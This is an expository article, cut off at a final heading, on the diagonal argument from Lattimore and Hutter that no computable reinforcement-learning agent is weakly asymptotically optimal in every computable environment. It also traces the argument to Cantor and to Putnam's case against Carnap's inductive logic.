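# The diagonal argument that no computable agent can be optimal in every computable environment

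## Agents, environments and hypothesis classes

Reinforcement learning studies agents that act in an unknown environment and try to collect as much reward as they can. The diagonal argument shows that no computable agent, meaning one that is a computer program, does well in every computable environment, even in the long run. Given the agent's program, one can write an environment program that runs a copy of the agent to predict its next action, then rewards only the other action. The agent earns nothing at any step, although a program that did the opposite would earn the maximum at every step. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) states this limit on computable agents as a theorem.

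### Histories, policies and environments

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment then responds with an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The *history* is the finite record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. The running example has two actions, "up" and "down", two possible rewards, 0 and 1, and no observations apart from the reward. One possible two-step history is (up, 1, up, 0).

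A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, for every history, including histories that the policy itself would never produce. For example, a policy that always goes up must still give an action for a history that begins with "down". A slightly more complex policy, win-stay, starts with up, repeats its last action if that action earned 1, and switches if it earned 0.

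An *environment*, written $\nu$, is a rule that gives the next observation and reward, or their probabilities, for every history and action. For example, in up-world the reward is 1 for up and 0 for down. In down-world it is the reverse. In alternating world the reward is 1 for up at odd-numbered steps, 1 for down at even-numbered steps, and 0 otherwise. All three are deterministic; an environment whose reward depended on a coin toss would be stochastic.

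The agent and environment affect each other only through actions, observations and rewards. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the dualistic model and notes that it fits a chess program better than a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on. An environment in this model can still contain a copy of the agent's program, just as a chess program could contain a copy of its opponent.

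### Value, and a lenient standard of success

An infinite sum of rewards may have no finite total, so the theory discounts later rewards. A discount function gives each time step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k \geq 0$, and the weights have a finite sum. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ that ends just before step $t$, is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\Big|\; h\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k .$$

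The expectation is over the randomness in the policy and the environment. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every step, so values at early and late steps are comparable. With $\gamma_k = (1/2)^k$, the next reward has weight 1/2, the one after it 1/4, and so on. In up-world the policy "always up" has value 1. A policy that plays up at odd steps and down at even steps has value 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 before an odd step and 1/3 before an even one.

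The *best achievable value*, $V^*_{\nu}(h)$, is the highest value any policy can have after $h$. If the sets of actions and observations are finite and rewards are bounded, some deterministic policy attains it. In the three environments above, it is 1 after every history, because the right actions earn 1 each time from then on, whatever mistakes came before.

An agent that starts out ignorant will make mistakes, so it would be unfair to demand the best achievable value from the first step. Lattimore and Hutter therefore ask about the long run. Write $h_t$ for the history before step $t$ when $\pi$ interacts with $\mu$. The policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

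$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^*_{\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\big] = 0 .$$

Weak asymptotic optimality allows an agent to make serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a vanishing fraction of its time. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value to go to zero. For computable discount functions, no policy, computable or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, so the weak version is more interesting to test.

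Whether a policy is weakly asymptotically optimal always depends on the class of environments. Win-stay is optimal in this sense in the class made up of up-world and down-world. In up-world it is right from the start. In down-world it loses the first reward, switches, and earns every reward after that. With the discount above, its gap in down-world is 1/2 at step one and 0 afterwards, so the average over $n$ steps is $1/(2n)$. Win-stay is no longer optimal if alternating world is added to the class. There it plays up and earns 1, stays with up and earns 0, then switches to down just as the reward moves back to up. It never earns anything after the first step, so its average gap tends to 1, the largest possible value. A policy that starts with up and alternates would earn every reward.

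The standard is also easier to meet than it looks. Suppose an agent's first action triggers a disaster after which every action earns 0. The best achievable value from then on is also 0, so the gap is 0 and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as probably unavoidable for learning agents in environments that contain traps. Meeting the standard is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, but an agent that fails it while the best achievable value stays at 1 throughout has done about as badly as possible.

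### What "computable" requires

A deterministic policy is *computable* if a single program takes any history as input, prints the action, and halts. A deterministic environment is computable if a program does the same for the next observation and reward. If the policy or environment is stochastic, the program also takes an error bound, prints a fraction within that bound of the true probability, and halts.

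The argument that follows depends on the program halting on every history. If a policy's program ran forever on some history, the policy would have no action there. An environment that called the program as a subroutine would hang at the same point, so it would not be computable. We could not screen out the faulty programs beforehand, because no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will end. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) made a similar distinction for machines that print digits. He called a machine "circular" if it prints only finitely many digits and "circle-free" otherwise.

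A notion weaker than computability also matters later. A number or function is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approximate it from below, even if there is no way to know how close the current value is. Leike's example is the probability that a universal computer, with coin flips for its program, prints something that starts with a given string. One can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\text{length}}$ to the total each time one of them prints the string, where length is the length of that program. The total never decreases, but one can't tell how close it is to the true probability, because programs that haven't printed the string yet may still do so.

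A function is *limit computable* if a program's successive guesses converge to it, even if there is no way to know when they have settled. The guesses may go up as well as down. The halting problem is limit computable because a program can guess "no" until the given program halts, then change to "yes". The guess changes at most once, but someone who sees a "no" cannot know if it is final. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) compare such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which one can interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer.

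### Priors, mixtures and the value of having the truth in the class

A Bayesian agent deals with an unknown environment by spreading its belief over many candidates. Its *hypothesis class* $\mathcal{M}$ is a finite or countably infinite set of environments, and its *prior* gives each $\nu$ in the class a positive weight $w(\nu)$, with the weights adding up to 1. Write $\nu(h)$ for the probability that $\nu$ gives to the observations and rewards in $h$, taking the actions in $h$ as given. The *Bayesian mixture* is the weighted average

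$$\xi(h) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(h),$$

and after the history $h$ each environment has the *posterior weight*

$$w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)} .$$

An environment gains weight if it assigned the history a higher probability than the weighted average, and one that assigned it probability zero has zero weight from then on. The mixture is itself an environment, so a policy has a value in it, which is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments: $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if it has the highest value under the agent's mixture at every history it meets.

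If the prior weights are 0.4 for up-world, 0.4 for down-world and 0.2 for alternating world, up is the better first action because it is rewarded with probability 0.6. If it is rewarded, down-world is ruled out, up-world has weight 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 and alternating world has weight 1/3, so the Bayes-optimal agent goes up again. If this earns 0, only alternating world is left, and the agent alternates correctly from then on. It loses one reward in total, whereas win-stay lost almost all of them.

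This worked because alternating world had a positive prior weight. The general condition, that the true environment $\mu$ has positive prior probability, goes by the name of *realizability*, or a *grain of truth*. It guarantees that

$$\xi(h) \geq w(\mu)\,\mu(h) \quad \text{for every history } h,$$

because $w(\mu)\mu(h)$ is one of the terms in the sum that defines $\xi(h)$. With a prior weight of 0.2, the mixture can never give a history less than a fifth of its true probability, however long the history grows. If the mixture kept predicting noticeably worse than the truth, the ratio between the two would sink below any such bound. Leike makes this exact by way of a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. For any policy $\pi$ that the agent follows in $\mu$, the difference $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)$ tends to zero with probability 1. The agent learns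 what its own way of acting is worth.

Without realizability, an agent's posterior may be undefined. For example, suppose an agent has a prior over only up-world and down-world but is acting in alternating world. After the history "up, 1, up, 0", the mixture assigns that history probability zero, so the formula for the posterior weights divides by zero.

Leike stresses that realizability has a limit, because the agent learns about the actions it takes but may stay wrong forever about those it does not take. Suppose that in two new environments, up pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. In the first, down never pays, and in the second it always pays 1. The second is the true environment and has prior weight $w$, and the discount is the same as before. Going up forever is worth 1/2. Trying down once, and staying with it only if it pays, is worth $w + (1-w)/4$, which is more than 1/2 only if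 $w$ is above 1/3. With a smaller weight, the Bayes-optimal agent goes up forever. Up pays with the same probability in both environments, so the weights never change. The agent's forecasts of its own rewards are perfectly accurate, but its policy is worth 1/2, while going down forever would be worth 1.

### AIXI

The best-known Bayesian agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a mixture over all lower semicomputable environments, a class that includes every computable one. It gives each environment $\nu$ a prior weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where the *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of $\nu$. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits shorter than another's thus starts with roughly a thousand times the weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*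 (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent because its hypothesis class is arguably the most general there is. However, AIXI maximises an average over that class, so it can still do poorly in particular environments. AIXI is also incomputable, meaning that no program gives its action on every history. The diagonal argument therefore does not apply to AIXI directly, though it does apply to every program that approximates AIXI.

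### The diagonal method

The argument uses a method that Georg Cantor used in *On an elementary question in set theory* (1891) to show that no list, even an infinite one, contains every infinite sequence of two symbols. He wrote the symbols as *m* and *w*. With 0 and 1 instead, the top corner of such a list might look like this.

| Sequence | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit | 5th digit | … |
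|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| $s_2$ | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| $s_3$ | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | … |
| $s_4$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 1 | … |
| $s_5$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | … |
| $d$ (diagonal flipped) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

The $n$th digit of the new sequence $d$ is the flipped $n$th digit of $s_n$, the $n$th sequence on the list. Since $d$ differs from every $s_n$ in the $n$th digit, it is not on the list. Adding $d$ at the top does not complete the list, because flipping the digits on the new list's diagonal gives another missing sequence.

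Cantor used this construction to study the sizes of infinite sets, but it also applies to programs. Suppose one program generates the whole list: given $n$ and $k$, it halts with the $k$th digit of $s_n$. Then $d$ is computable too, because a program can compute the $n$th digit of $s_n$ and print the other symbol. So no program can generate a list of exactly the computable sequences, because the list would omit $d$. A program can list all programs, shortest first, but some of them stall partway through their sequence, which leaves no digit to flip. A computable policy always outputs an action, so the construction works with the history in place of $n$ and the policy's next action as the symbol to flip.

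## An environment that runs the agent and pays for the opposite action

A computable policy halts with an action on every history, so another program can call it as a subroutine. The *counter-environment* $\nu_\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ does exactly this. Lattimore and Hutter use it to prove the second part of their Theorem 8, drawing on an earlier lemma by Shane Legg about predicting sequences. With two actions and no observations apart from the reward, the whole environment fits in a few lines:

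```
counter-environment(history, action):
    predicted = π(history)      # run the stored copy of π
    if action ≠ predicted:
        return reward 1
    else:
        return reward 0
```

The environment's code includes the program of $\pi$, whichever agent is acting. When another agent acts, the environment runs $\pi$ on the history that agent has produced to compute what $\pi$ would do next, then rewards the opposite action.

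The environment needs a copy of the agent so that it can make a reward available at every step, on the one action that $\pi$ does not take. If it instead gave a reward of 0 for every action, the best achievable value would be 0, and the agent would still be optimal there.

### The proof

The theorem states that no computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Take any computable policy $\pi$.

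1. The counter-environment belongs to the class. Given a history and an action, its program runs $\pi$, which halts, then compares two actions and prints a reward.
2. The best achievable value is $V^*_{\nu_\pi}(h) = 1$ at every history $h$. Let $\bar\pi$ be the policy that runs $\pi$ on the history and plays the other action. From $h$ onwards it earns 1 at every step, so its discounted rewards add up to $\Gamma_t$, and dividing by $\Gamma_t$ gives 1. No policy can have a higher value.
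3. The agent's own value is $V^{\pi}_{\nu_\pi}(h) = 0$ at every history $h$. At each step the agent and the environment run the same program on the same history, so they get the same action, and that action pays 0.
4. The shortfall is therefore 1 at every step, and for every $n$

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^*_{\nu_\pi}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\nu_\pi}(h_t)\big] = \frac{1}{n}\cdot n = 1 .$$

The limit is 1, and weak asymptotic optimality requires 0.

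Theorem 8 assumes a computable discount function, but this part of the proof works for any discount function, because the weights cancel when the rewards are all 0 or all 1.

Steps 2 and 3 hold at every history, including histories that $\pi$ would never produce. An agent that switched from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$ after a million steps would earn every reward from then on, and switching back to $\pi$ would stop the rewards at once. So neither traps nor irreversible early mistakes cause the agent's failure. The policy $\bar\pi$ is also computable, and its program is only about a line longer than that of $\pi$.

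### A learner that never earns anything

An example is a learner with two hypotheses. Under $H_U$, up is rewarded with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1. Under $H_D$, these probabilities are swapped. The learner starts with a belief of 0.5 in each hypothesis, plays the action it believes is more likely to be rewarded, and breaks ties with up. The following compares its first four rounds in its own counter-environment with those of an agent that always does the opposite.

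| Round | Learner's belief in $H_U$ | Learner's action | Reward it expects | Reward it gets | Opposite agent's action | Opposite agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | up | 0.5 | 0 | down | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | down | 0.82 | 0 | up | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | up | 0.5 | 0 | down | 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | down | 0.82 | 0 | up | 1 |

In round 1 the learner plays up and earns 0. Earning 0 from up has probability 0.1 under $H_U$ and 0.9 under $H_D$, so the learner's belief in $H_U$ falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1. It now expects down to earn a reward with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. In round 2 it plays down and again earns 0. Earning 0 from down has probability 0.9 under $H_U$ and 0.1 under $H_D$, so the belief returns to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 and the cycle repeats forever. The learner expects an average of 0.66 per round but always earns 0.

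Each hypothesis gives ten unpaid rounds in a row a probability of only $0.09^5$, about six in a million. But the learner's updating only compares the two hypotheses with each other, and after every even-numbered round the results so far are equally probable under both, so the learner cannot detect from this calculation that both are wrong.

More exploration would not help the learner tell its hypotheses apart, because both actions are equally informative. No reward after up is as strong evidence for $H_D$ as a reward after down, and no reward after down is as strong evidence for $H_U$ as a reward after up. The learner therefore loses no future reward by taking the action more likely to be rewarded now. It is Bayes-optimal for its two hypotheses under any discount function, but it still earns 0 forever.

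The same symmetry makes the counter-environment's behavior much simpler than its code. Whether the player goes up and earns 0 or goes down and earns 1, the stored learner's belief moves from 0.5 to 0.1, and in the next round it moves back whatever the player does. So the environment rewards down in odd rounds and up in even rounds, whoever is playing. One could replace the stored learner with a round counter, and no agent could detect the change. This environment is alternating world with the two actions swapped. Win-stay, the simple policy from the previous section, has the same counter-environment, since it also plays down after an unrewarded up or a rewarded down, and up after an unrewarded down or a rewarded up.

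Lattimore and Hutter describe the counter-environment as roughly as complex as the policy. That is a fair description of the program, which consists of the policy's code and a few extra lines, but the example shows that an environment with the same behaviour can be far simpler than the agent it defeats.

### Testing the premises

The theorem requires $\pi$ to halt on every history, and an agent that fails to halt on one never acts again after reaching it. The theorem can also be extended to such agents by limiting the number of computation steps they may take per action and making them play up if they run out. Every program then becomes a computable policy, so the theorem applies to it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) needs a similar limit to make an agent's expected reward computable. It notes that a finite number of rounds is not enough by itself, so it also assumes finitely many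 actions and observations, computable rational rewards and probabilities, and a cap on the agent's computation per step.

The environment's copy also has to act exactly as the agent does, which can go wrong in real software. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) discuss this problem in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. They published a library of environments that hold copies of the agent, and they call a type of agent *semi-deterministic* if two copies with identical training always act identically within the same run of a larger program. Agents that write to a shared file can fail this condition, because running the copy may change what the original does. A deterministic policy depends only on the history, so it meets the condition automatically. Policies that choose at random need separate treatment.

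If the agent learns, the environment's copy of it has to learn too. The environment has the full history it needs to train the copy, because it receives every action and produces every observation and reward. It can keep one copy and train it a step at a time, as Alexander and colleagues do in their code, instead of replaying the whole history at every step.

The agent would do much better if the environment's copy of it did not learn. Suppose the environment always ran the two-hypothesis learner on the empty history. The copy would output "up" every time, so the environment would always reward "down". The real learner would lose the first round, switch to "down", and earn every reward after that.

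The proof needs at least two actions. If there are more, the environment gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one $\pi$ takes, and the proof stays the same. An agent that picked one of ten actions at random would then average 0.9 per step, while $\pi$ would still get 0. To make the environment harder for other agents, one can number the actions and reward only the one that comes after $\pi$'s. Lattimore and Hutter add that their negative results also hold for countably infinite sets of actions and observations.

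Any two different rewards would work in place of 0 and 1, and the agent's shortfall would then be the difference between them. Lattimore and Hutter also consider dropping the discount function and allowing only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, and they note that their negative results still hold. One way to adapt the counter-environment is to have it give a single reward of 1, the first time the player departs from $\pi$. The agent never departs from its own policy, so it earns nothing, although a total reward of 1 remains available at every step.

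### Simulating the environment back

Suppose the agent tries to work out which action its counter-environment rewards by running the environment's program on the current history, with up as the action. That program calls the agent on the same history, the agent runs the environment's program again, and so on. Each call waits for the next, so none returns. The agent therefore never outputs an action on that history, so it is not a computable policy.

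The agent can avoid this regress by cutting it off at some depth. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that always plays up. Let $\pi_1$ assume that the environment contains $\pi_0$ and therefore play down. Let $\pi_2$ assume that the environment contains $\pi_1$ and therefore play up, and so on. Each policy in this series would earn every reward in the counter-environment of the one before it. But the counter-environment of $\pi_5$ contains $\pi_5$, while $\pi_5$ assumes that it contains $\pi_4$. The environment runs the whole five-level calculation, gets "down", and rewards up. A deeper cutoff gives a different policy, which has its own counter-environment. The same happens if the agent stops after a fixed amount of computation, because the environment's copy stops at the same point with the same answer.

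Complete self-knowledge would not help the agent either. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, observes that a Bayesian agent that is certain of every logical truth and knows its own source code should know its own action. Suppose such an agent also knew that it was in its counter-environment. If it knew it was about to play up, it would know that down earns the reward. But if it then played down, its belief about its own action would have been false, and the environment would have predicted down and rewarded up. To earn the reward, the agent's program would have to output something other than its own output on the same input, which is impossible.

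### Each agent has its own bad environment

By the theorem, for every computable policy there is a computable environment in which that policy fails ($\forall\pi\,\exists\nu$). The theorem does not establish the much stronger claim that there is one environment in which every computable policy fails ($\exists\nu\,\forall\pi$).

The stronger claim is false. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) proves that for any agent in any single deterministic environment, there is an agent that earns the same total reward by ignoring everything and following a fixed list of actions. In the two-hypothesis example, that list is "down, up, down, up" and so on. Alexander concludes that no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence.

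The list might be incomputable in some environments, so this lemma does not quite show that a *computable* agent can succeed. To fill the gap, take any deterministic computable environment and the discount $\gamma_k = (1/2)^k$. At step $k$, a program written for that environment can search far enough ahead to choose an action that loses at most $2^{-k}$ in value. From step $t$ onwards these losses add up to at most $2^{-t} + 2^{-t-1} + \dots = 2^{1-t}$, which tends to zero. So every such environment has a computable agent that is asymptotically optimal in it, but no single computable agent succeeds in all of them.

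If the two-hypothesis learner is given the environment that defeated it as a third hypothesis, it becomes a new policy with a new counter-environment, which is also why adding the missing sequence to Cantor's list failed. Suppose the new learner starts with a belief of 1/2 in the third hypothesis and 1/4 in each of the old ones. It expects down to earn a reward in the first round with probability 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.225 = 0.75, so it plays down, and it goes on to earn every reward in the environment where the old learner earned none. In the new counter-environment, however, its first down earns 0, which rules out the third hypothesis. Its belief in $H_U$ goes to 0.9, then to 0.5, and then alternates between 0.1 and 0.5, and it never earns a reward.

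Incomputable agents can escape the diagonal argument. Lattimore and Hutter construct one that is weakly asymptotically optimal, with probability 1, in all deterministic computable environments when the discount is geometric, such as $(1/2)^k$. Most of the time, the agent acts optimally for the first environment, on a list of all these environments, that fits the history so far. At step $n$ it also has a probability of $1/n$ of starting a burst of random actions about $\log n$ steps long, which lets it find out if it has the wrong environment. These bursts become rare enough that the reward lost to them averages out to zero. No program can find the first environment on the list that fits the history, so the agent is incomputable. An environment that ran this agent would also be incomputable, so it would fall outside the class.

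*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more. If its horizon is bounded, its value approaches the best achievable value with probability 1 in every computable environment, including stochastic ones. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's earlier proof that strong asymptotic optimality is impossible, which covers only policies that make no random choices.

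### A stored copy and a predictor of whoever is playing

It is easy to confuse the counter-environment with a predictor that models whichever agent happens to be playing. Alexander and colleagues make the difference precise. An ordinary environment is a function of the history and the action. An *extended environment* is a function of the history, the action and the agent itself. To see how the two are related, define

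$$D(\rho, h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \neq \rho(h), \\ 0 & \text{if } a = \rho(h), \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is a deterministic policy. If $\rho$ is always one particular policy $\pi$, then $D$ is the counter-environment $\nu_\pi$, an ordinary environment. If $\rho$ is whoever is playing, $D$ is an extended environment. The two treat $\pi$ alike but treat its opposite $\bar\pi$ very differently.

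| Player | Reward per step with a stored copy of $\pi$ | Reward per step with a predictor of the player |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\bar\pi$ | 1 | 0 |

The predictor reverses the order of the quantifiers, since this single environment defeats every deterministic agent. No deterministic agent does better in it than any other, so it can't show that any of them falls short.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study extended environments of this type. In their *Newcomblike decision processes*, the rewards and the next state depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. One of their examples is Death in Damascus, a problem from decision theory. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the traveller will be. The traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death and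 0 for meeting him. Death can predict the probabilities with which the traveller chooses, but he can't predict the outcome of a coin toss. If the traveller stays in Damascus with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p \cdot 10(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot 10p = 20p(1-p).$$

This is 0 if the traveller is certain to stay or certain to flee, and it reaches its maximum of 5 at $p = 1/2$. Resolving to do the opposite of what he would otherwise have done gains him nothing, because Death predicts the new resolution too, whereas in a counter-environment the same resolution earns every reward.

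Bell and colleagues also show that some standard learning algorithms cannot converge to a policy in Death in Damascus. They consider agents that estimate the value of each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent can converge to a policy only if every action the policy takes is a best action for an agent that follows it. In Death in Damascus, only the even mixture meets this condition. An agent never mixes evenly if it plays the action with the highest estimate except for random exploration that becomes rarer over time. It therefore can't converge to any policy if it keeps exploring.

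Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary environment can model most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the problem involves a predictor. The predictor puts \$1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the player to also take a second box containing \$1,000. If the predictor is right with a fixed probability of 0.9 whatever the player does, taking one box pays \$900,000 on average and taking both pays \$101,000. These averages depend only on the action, so an ordinary environment with random rewards can reproduce them. An extended environment is necessary when the reward for the same action changes with the policy that produced it.

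Alexander and colleagues offer a test for telling ordinary environments from extended ones. The test compares two agents that act identically on every history they can produce but differ on some history that neither can reach. In an ordinary environment they must earn the same rewards, because their interaction with it never reveals the difference. An extended environment can determine what the agent would do after an action it never takes, and base rewards on that. The counter-environment is ordinary by this test, because it runs the same copy of $\pi$ whichever agent is interacting with it, so two agents that take the same actions earn the same rewards.

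Some extended environments also allow good performance but mislead ordinary learning agents. In Tempting Button, an example from Alexander and colleagues, a button appears in a quarter of the rounds. Pushing it gives a reward of 1, and not pushing it gives −1. In the other rounds, the player's action has no effect on the reward. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the player to check whether it would push a button if there were one, and gives −1 if it would and 1 if it would not. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per round, and one that never pushes averages +0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps, and the average rewards were −0.45 for Q-learning, −0.47 for DQN, −0.50 for A2C and −0.24 for PPO. This is as expected for agents that learn from the rewards that follow their actions, because pushing the button is rewarded whenever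 it appears. The counter-environment does not mislead a player in this way, because the action it rewards at each step is also the better one to take.

### Whether the test is rigged

An obvious objection to the theorem is that the test is rigged, because someone reads the agent's program and then writes an environment to make it fail. Any agent would fail such a test, so the failure seems to reveal nothing about the agent.

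The rule of a counter-environment is fixed before play begins and doesn't depend on who is playing, so any agent that plays the opposite of $\pi$ earns the maximum reward. The objection would be sound if the environment instead contained a predictor of whoever is playing, because then no deterministic agent could earn anything. It also doesn't matter that someone designed the environment with $\pi$ in mind. In the two-hypothesis example, someone who had never heard of the learner could have written an environment that rewards down in odd rounds and up in even ones. An agent that is optimal in all computable environments would have to do well in that one too, regardless of who wrote it or why.

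The objection is right that the theorem does not rank agents. With two actions, the counter-environment of $\bar\pi$ rewards exactly the actions that $\pi$ takes, so $\pi$ gets full reward there and $\bar\pi$ gets none. Leike proves a more general result using what he calls "buddy environments". Suppose a rival were at least as good as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. Then there must be a history after which $\pi$ is more likely than the rival to take a certain action. The buddy environment leads both agents to that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the action and 0 forever to one that does not. On average, $\pi$ gets more reward there than the rival does. Therefore, in any class containing all computable environments, no policy can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. This holds even for incomputable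 policies, because the buddy environment only has to store one finite history and one action, and never has to run $\pi$.

The difference between traps and avoidable failures answers another version of the objection, that the failure of computable agents is unsurprising because every agent fails somewhere. Leike gives an example with two environments. In the first, starting with $\alpha$ leads to reward 0 forever and starting with $\beta$ leads to reward 1 forever. In the second, the two are swapped. No policy, computable or not, is guaranteed to do well in both. But the wrong first action is a trap, and an agent can fall into a trap and still be weakly asymptotically optimal. In the counter-environment, the best achievable value stays at 1 forever, so no action is a trap, and the incomputable agent of Lattimore and Hutter shows that such failures are avoidable in principle.

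How much the result matters in practice depends on how often an agent meets environments that work against it. Lattimore and Hutter think the world is not adversarial in general, so an agent would rarely meet an environment tailored to its program. They make an exception for environments that are learning agents. An opponent that learns to predict a player can come to act much like a counter-environment without seeing the player's code, and the player can respond by becoming harder to predict. Lattimore and Hutter warn that this could lead to an arms race in complexity with no upper limit.

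## The older argument about predictors

Philosophers and statisticians used the diagonal argument against predictors long before Lattimore and Hutter used it against agents. A *predictor* takes no actions. It receives a sequence of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time, and before each symbol it gives the probability of a 1. The argument constructs a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the predictor gave the lower probability. This sequence takes the place of the counter-environment. The simpler setting makes it easier to work out how complex a sequence must be to make a predictor fail, and whether a more powerful kind of predictor could avoid this failure.

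### Putnam's case against Carnap

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to extend logic from proof to evidence. His inductive logic assigned a definite "degree of confirmation" to a hypothesis given the evidence. For example, if every raven so far has had two wings, the logic would give the probability that the next raven has two wings. Hilary Putnam argued in *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1963) that Carnap should abandon the project, because no definition of this kind could do as well as a reasonably good human judge of evidence. Putnam also described an inductive logic as the design for a learning machine. As Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Putnam took his proof to show that there could be no "cleverest possible" learning machine.

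The proof concerns two conditions on a predictor, stated here in their modern form. First, on every computable sequence, the probability that the predictor gives to the correct next symbol must tend to 1. Second, the predictor must be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that no predictor meets both.

Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one symbol at a time, starting from the empty sequence. At each step, the predictor's probabilities for the two possible next symbols add up to 1, so at least one symbol has a probability of at most 0.5, and we append that symbol. The resulting sequence is computable because the predictor is. But the correct next symbol never has a probability above 0.5, so its probability cannot tend to 1.

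A program can compute a probability only to within some error, so it may be unable to tell whether a value very close to 0.5 is above or below 0.5. But it can always find a symbol with a probability of at most 0.51, which is enough for the proof.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example of a computable predictor. After $k$ ones in $n$ symbols, it gives a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to the next symbol being 1. Suppose the next symbol is always the one that the rule considers less probable, or 1 if the two are equally probable. The rule starts at 1/2, so the first symbol is 1. It then gives 2/3 to another 1, so the second symbol is 0, which brings the rule back to 1/2. The sequence continues as 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and the rule gives the correct symbols probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule can't learn it because it only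 counts symbols and ignores their order.

Carnap accepted that the two conditions were incompatible and gave up the first. He thought an inductive logic only had to find "laws of finite span", in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. One of Putnam's examples of a pattern that a good method should find was, in effect, a sequence with a 1 at exactly the prime-numbered positions. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously.

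Carnap's restriction avoids the contradiction, at least for deterministic laws. If the last few symbols always determine the next one, the sequence eventually repeats the same block forever. A program can list all such sequences and predict with the first one that fits the symbols so far. Each mistake rules out one of the finitely many candidates listed before the true sequence, so the program makes only finitely many mistakes. The program still has a diagonal sequence, but that sequence never settles into a repeating block, so the restriction excludes it. The alternating sequence does follow a law of finite span, however, so Laplace's rule fails even under the restriction.

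The same method of going down a list works for other classes of sequences. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* presents a theorem that Jānis Bārzdiņš published in 1972. Say that a predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. By the theorem, a single computable predictor learns every sequence in a class if and only if a single program can generate a list of sequences that includes the whole class. No program can generate a list of sequences that includes all the computable ones, so no computable predictor learns them all.

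### Whether scientists can do better

Putnam thought the limit applied to Carnap's logic but not to science. Scientists propose hypotheses as they go, and he suggested that they use the earliest proposal that fits the data so far. If somebody proposes the true hypothesis, scientists who follow this rule will eventually adopt it and keep it.

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, objects that this method is incomplete because it does not specify where its hypotheses come from. No program can supply hypotheses that cover every computable pattern. A Bayesian method whose hypothesis class is left open also learns the true hypothesis whenever somebody adds it to the class. Putnam's comparison is therefore unfair to Carnap, because it compares a complete method with one that receives outside help. Sterkenburg concludes that either science cannot discover every computable pattern, or scientists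 come up with hypotheses by an incomputable process.

### Forecasts that cannot stay calibrated

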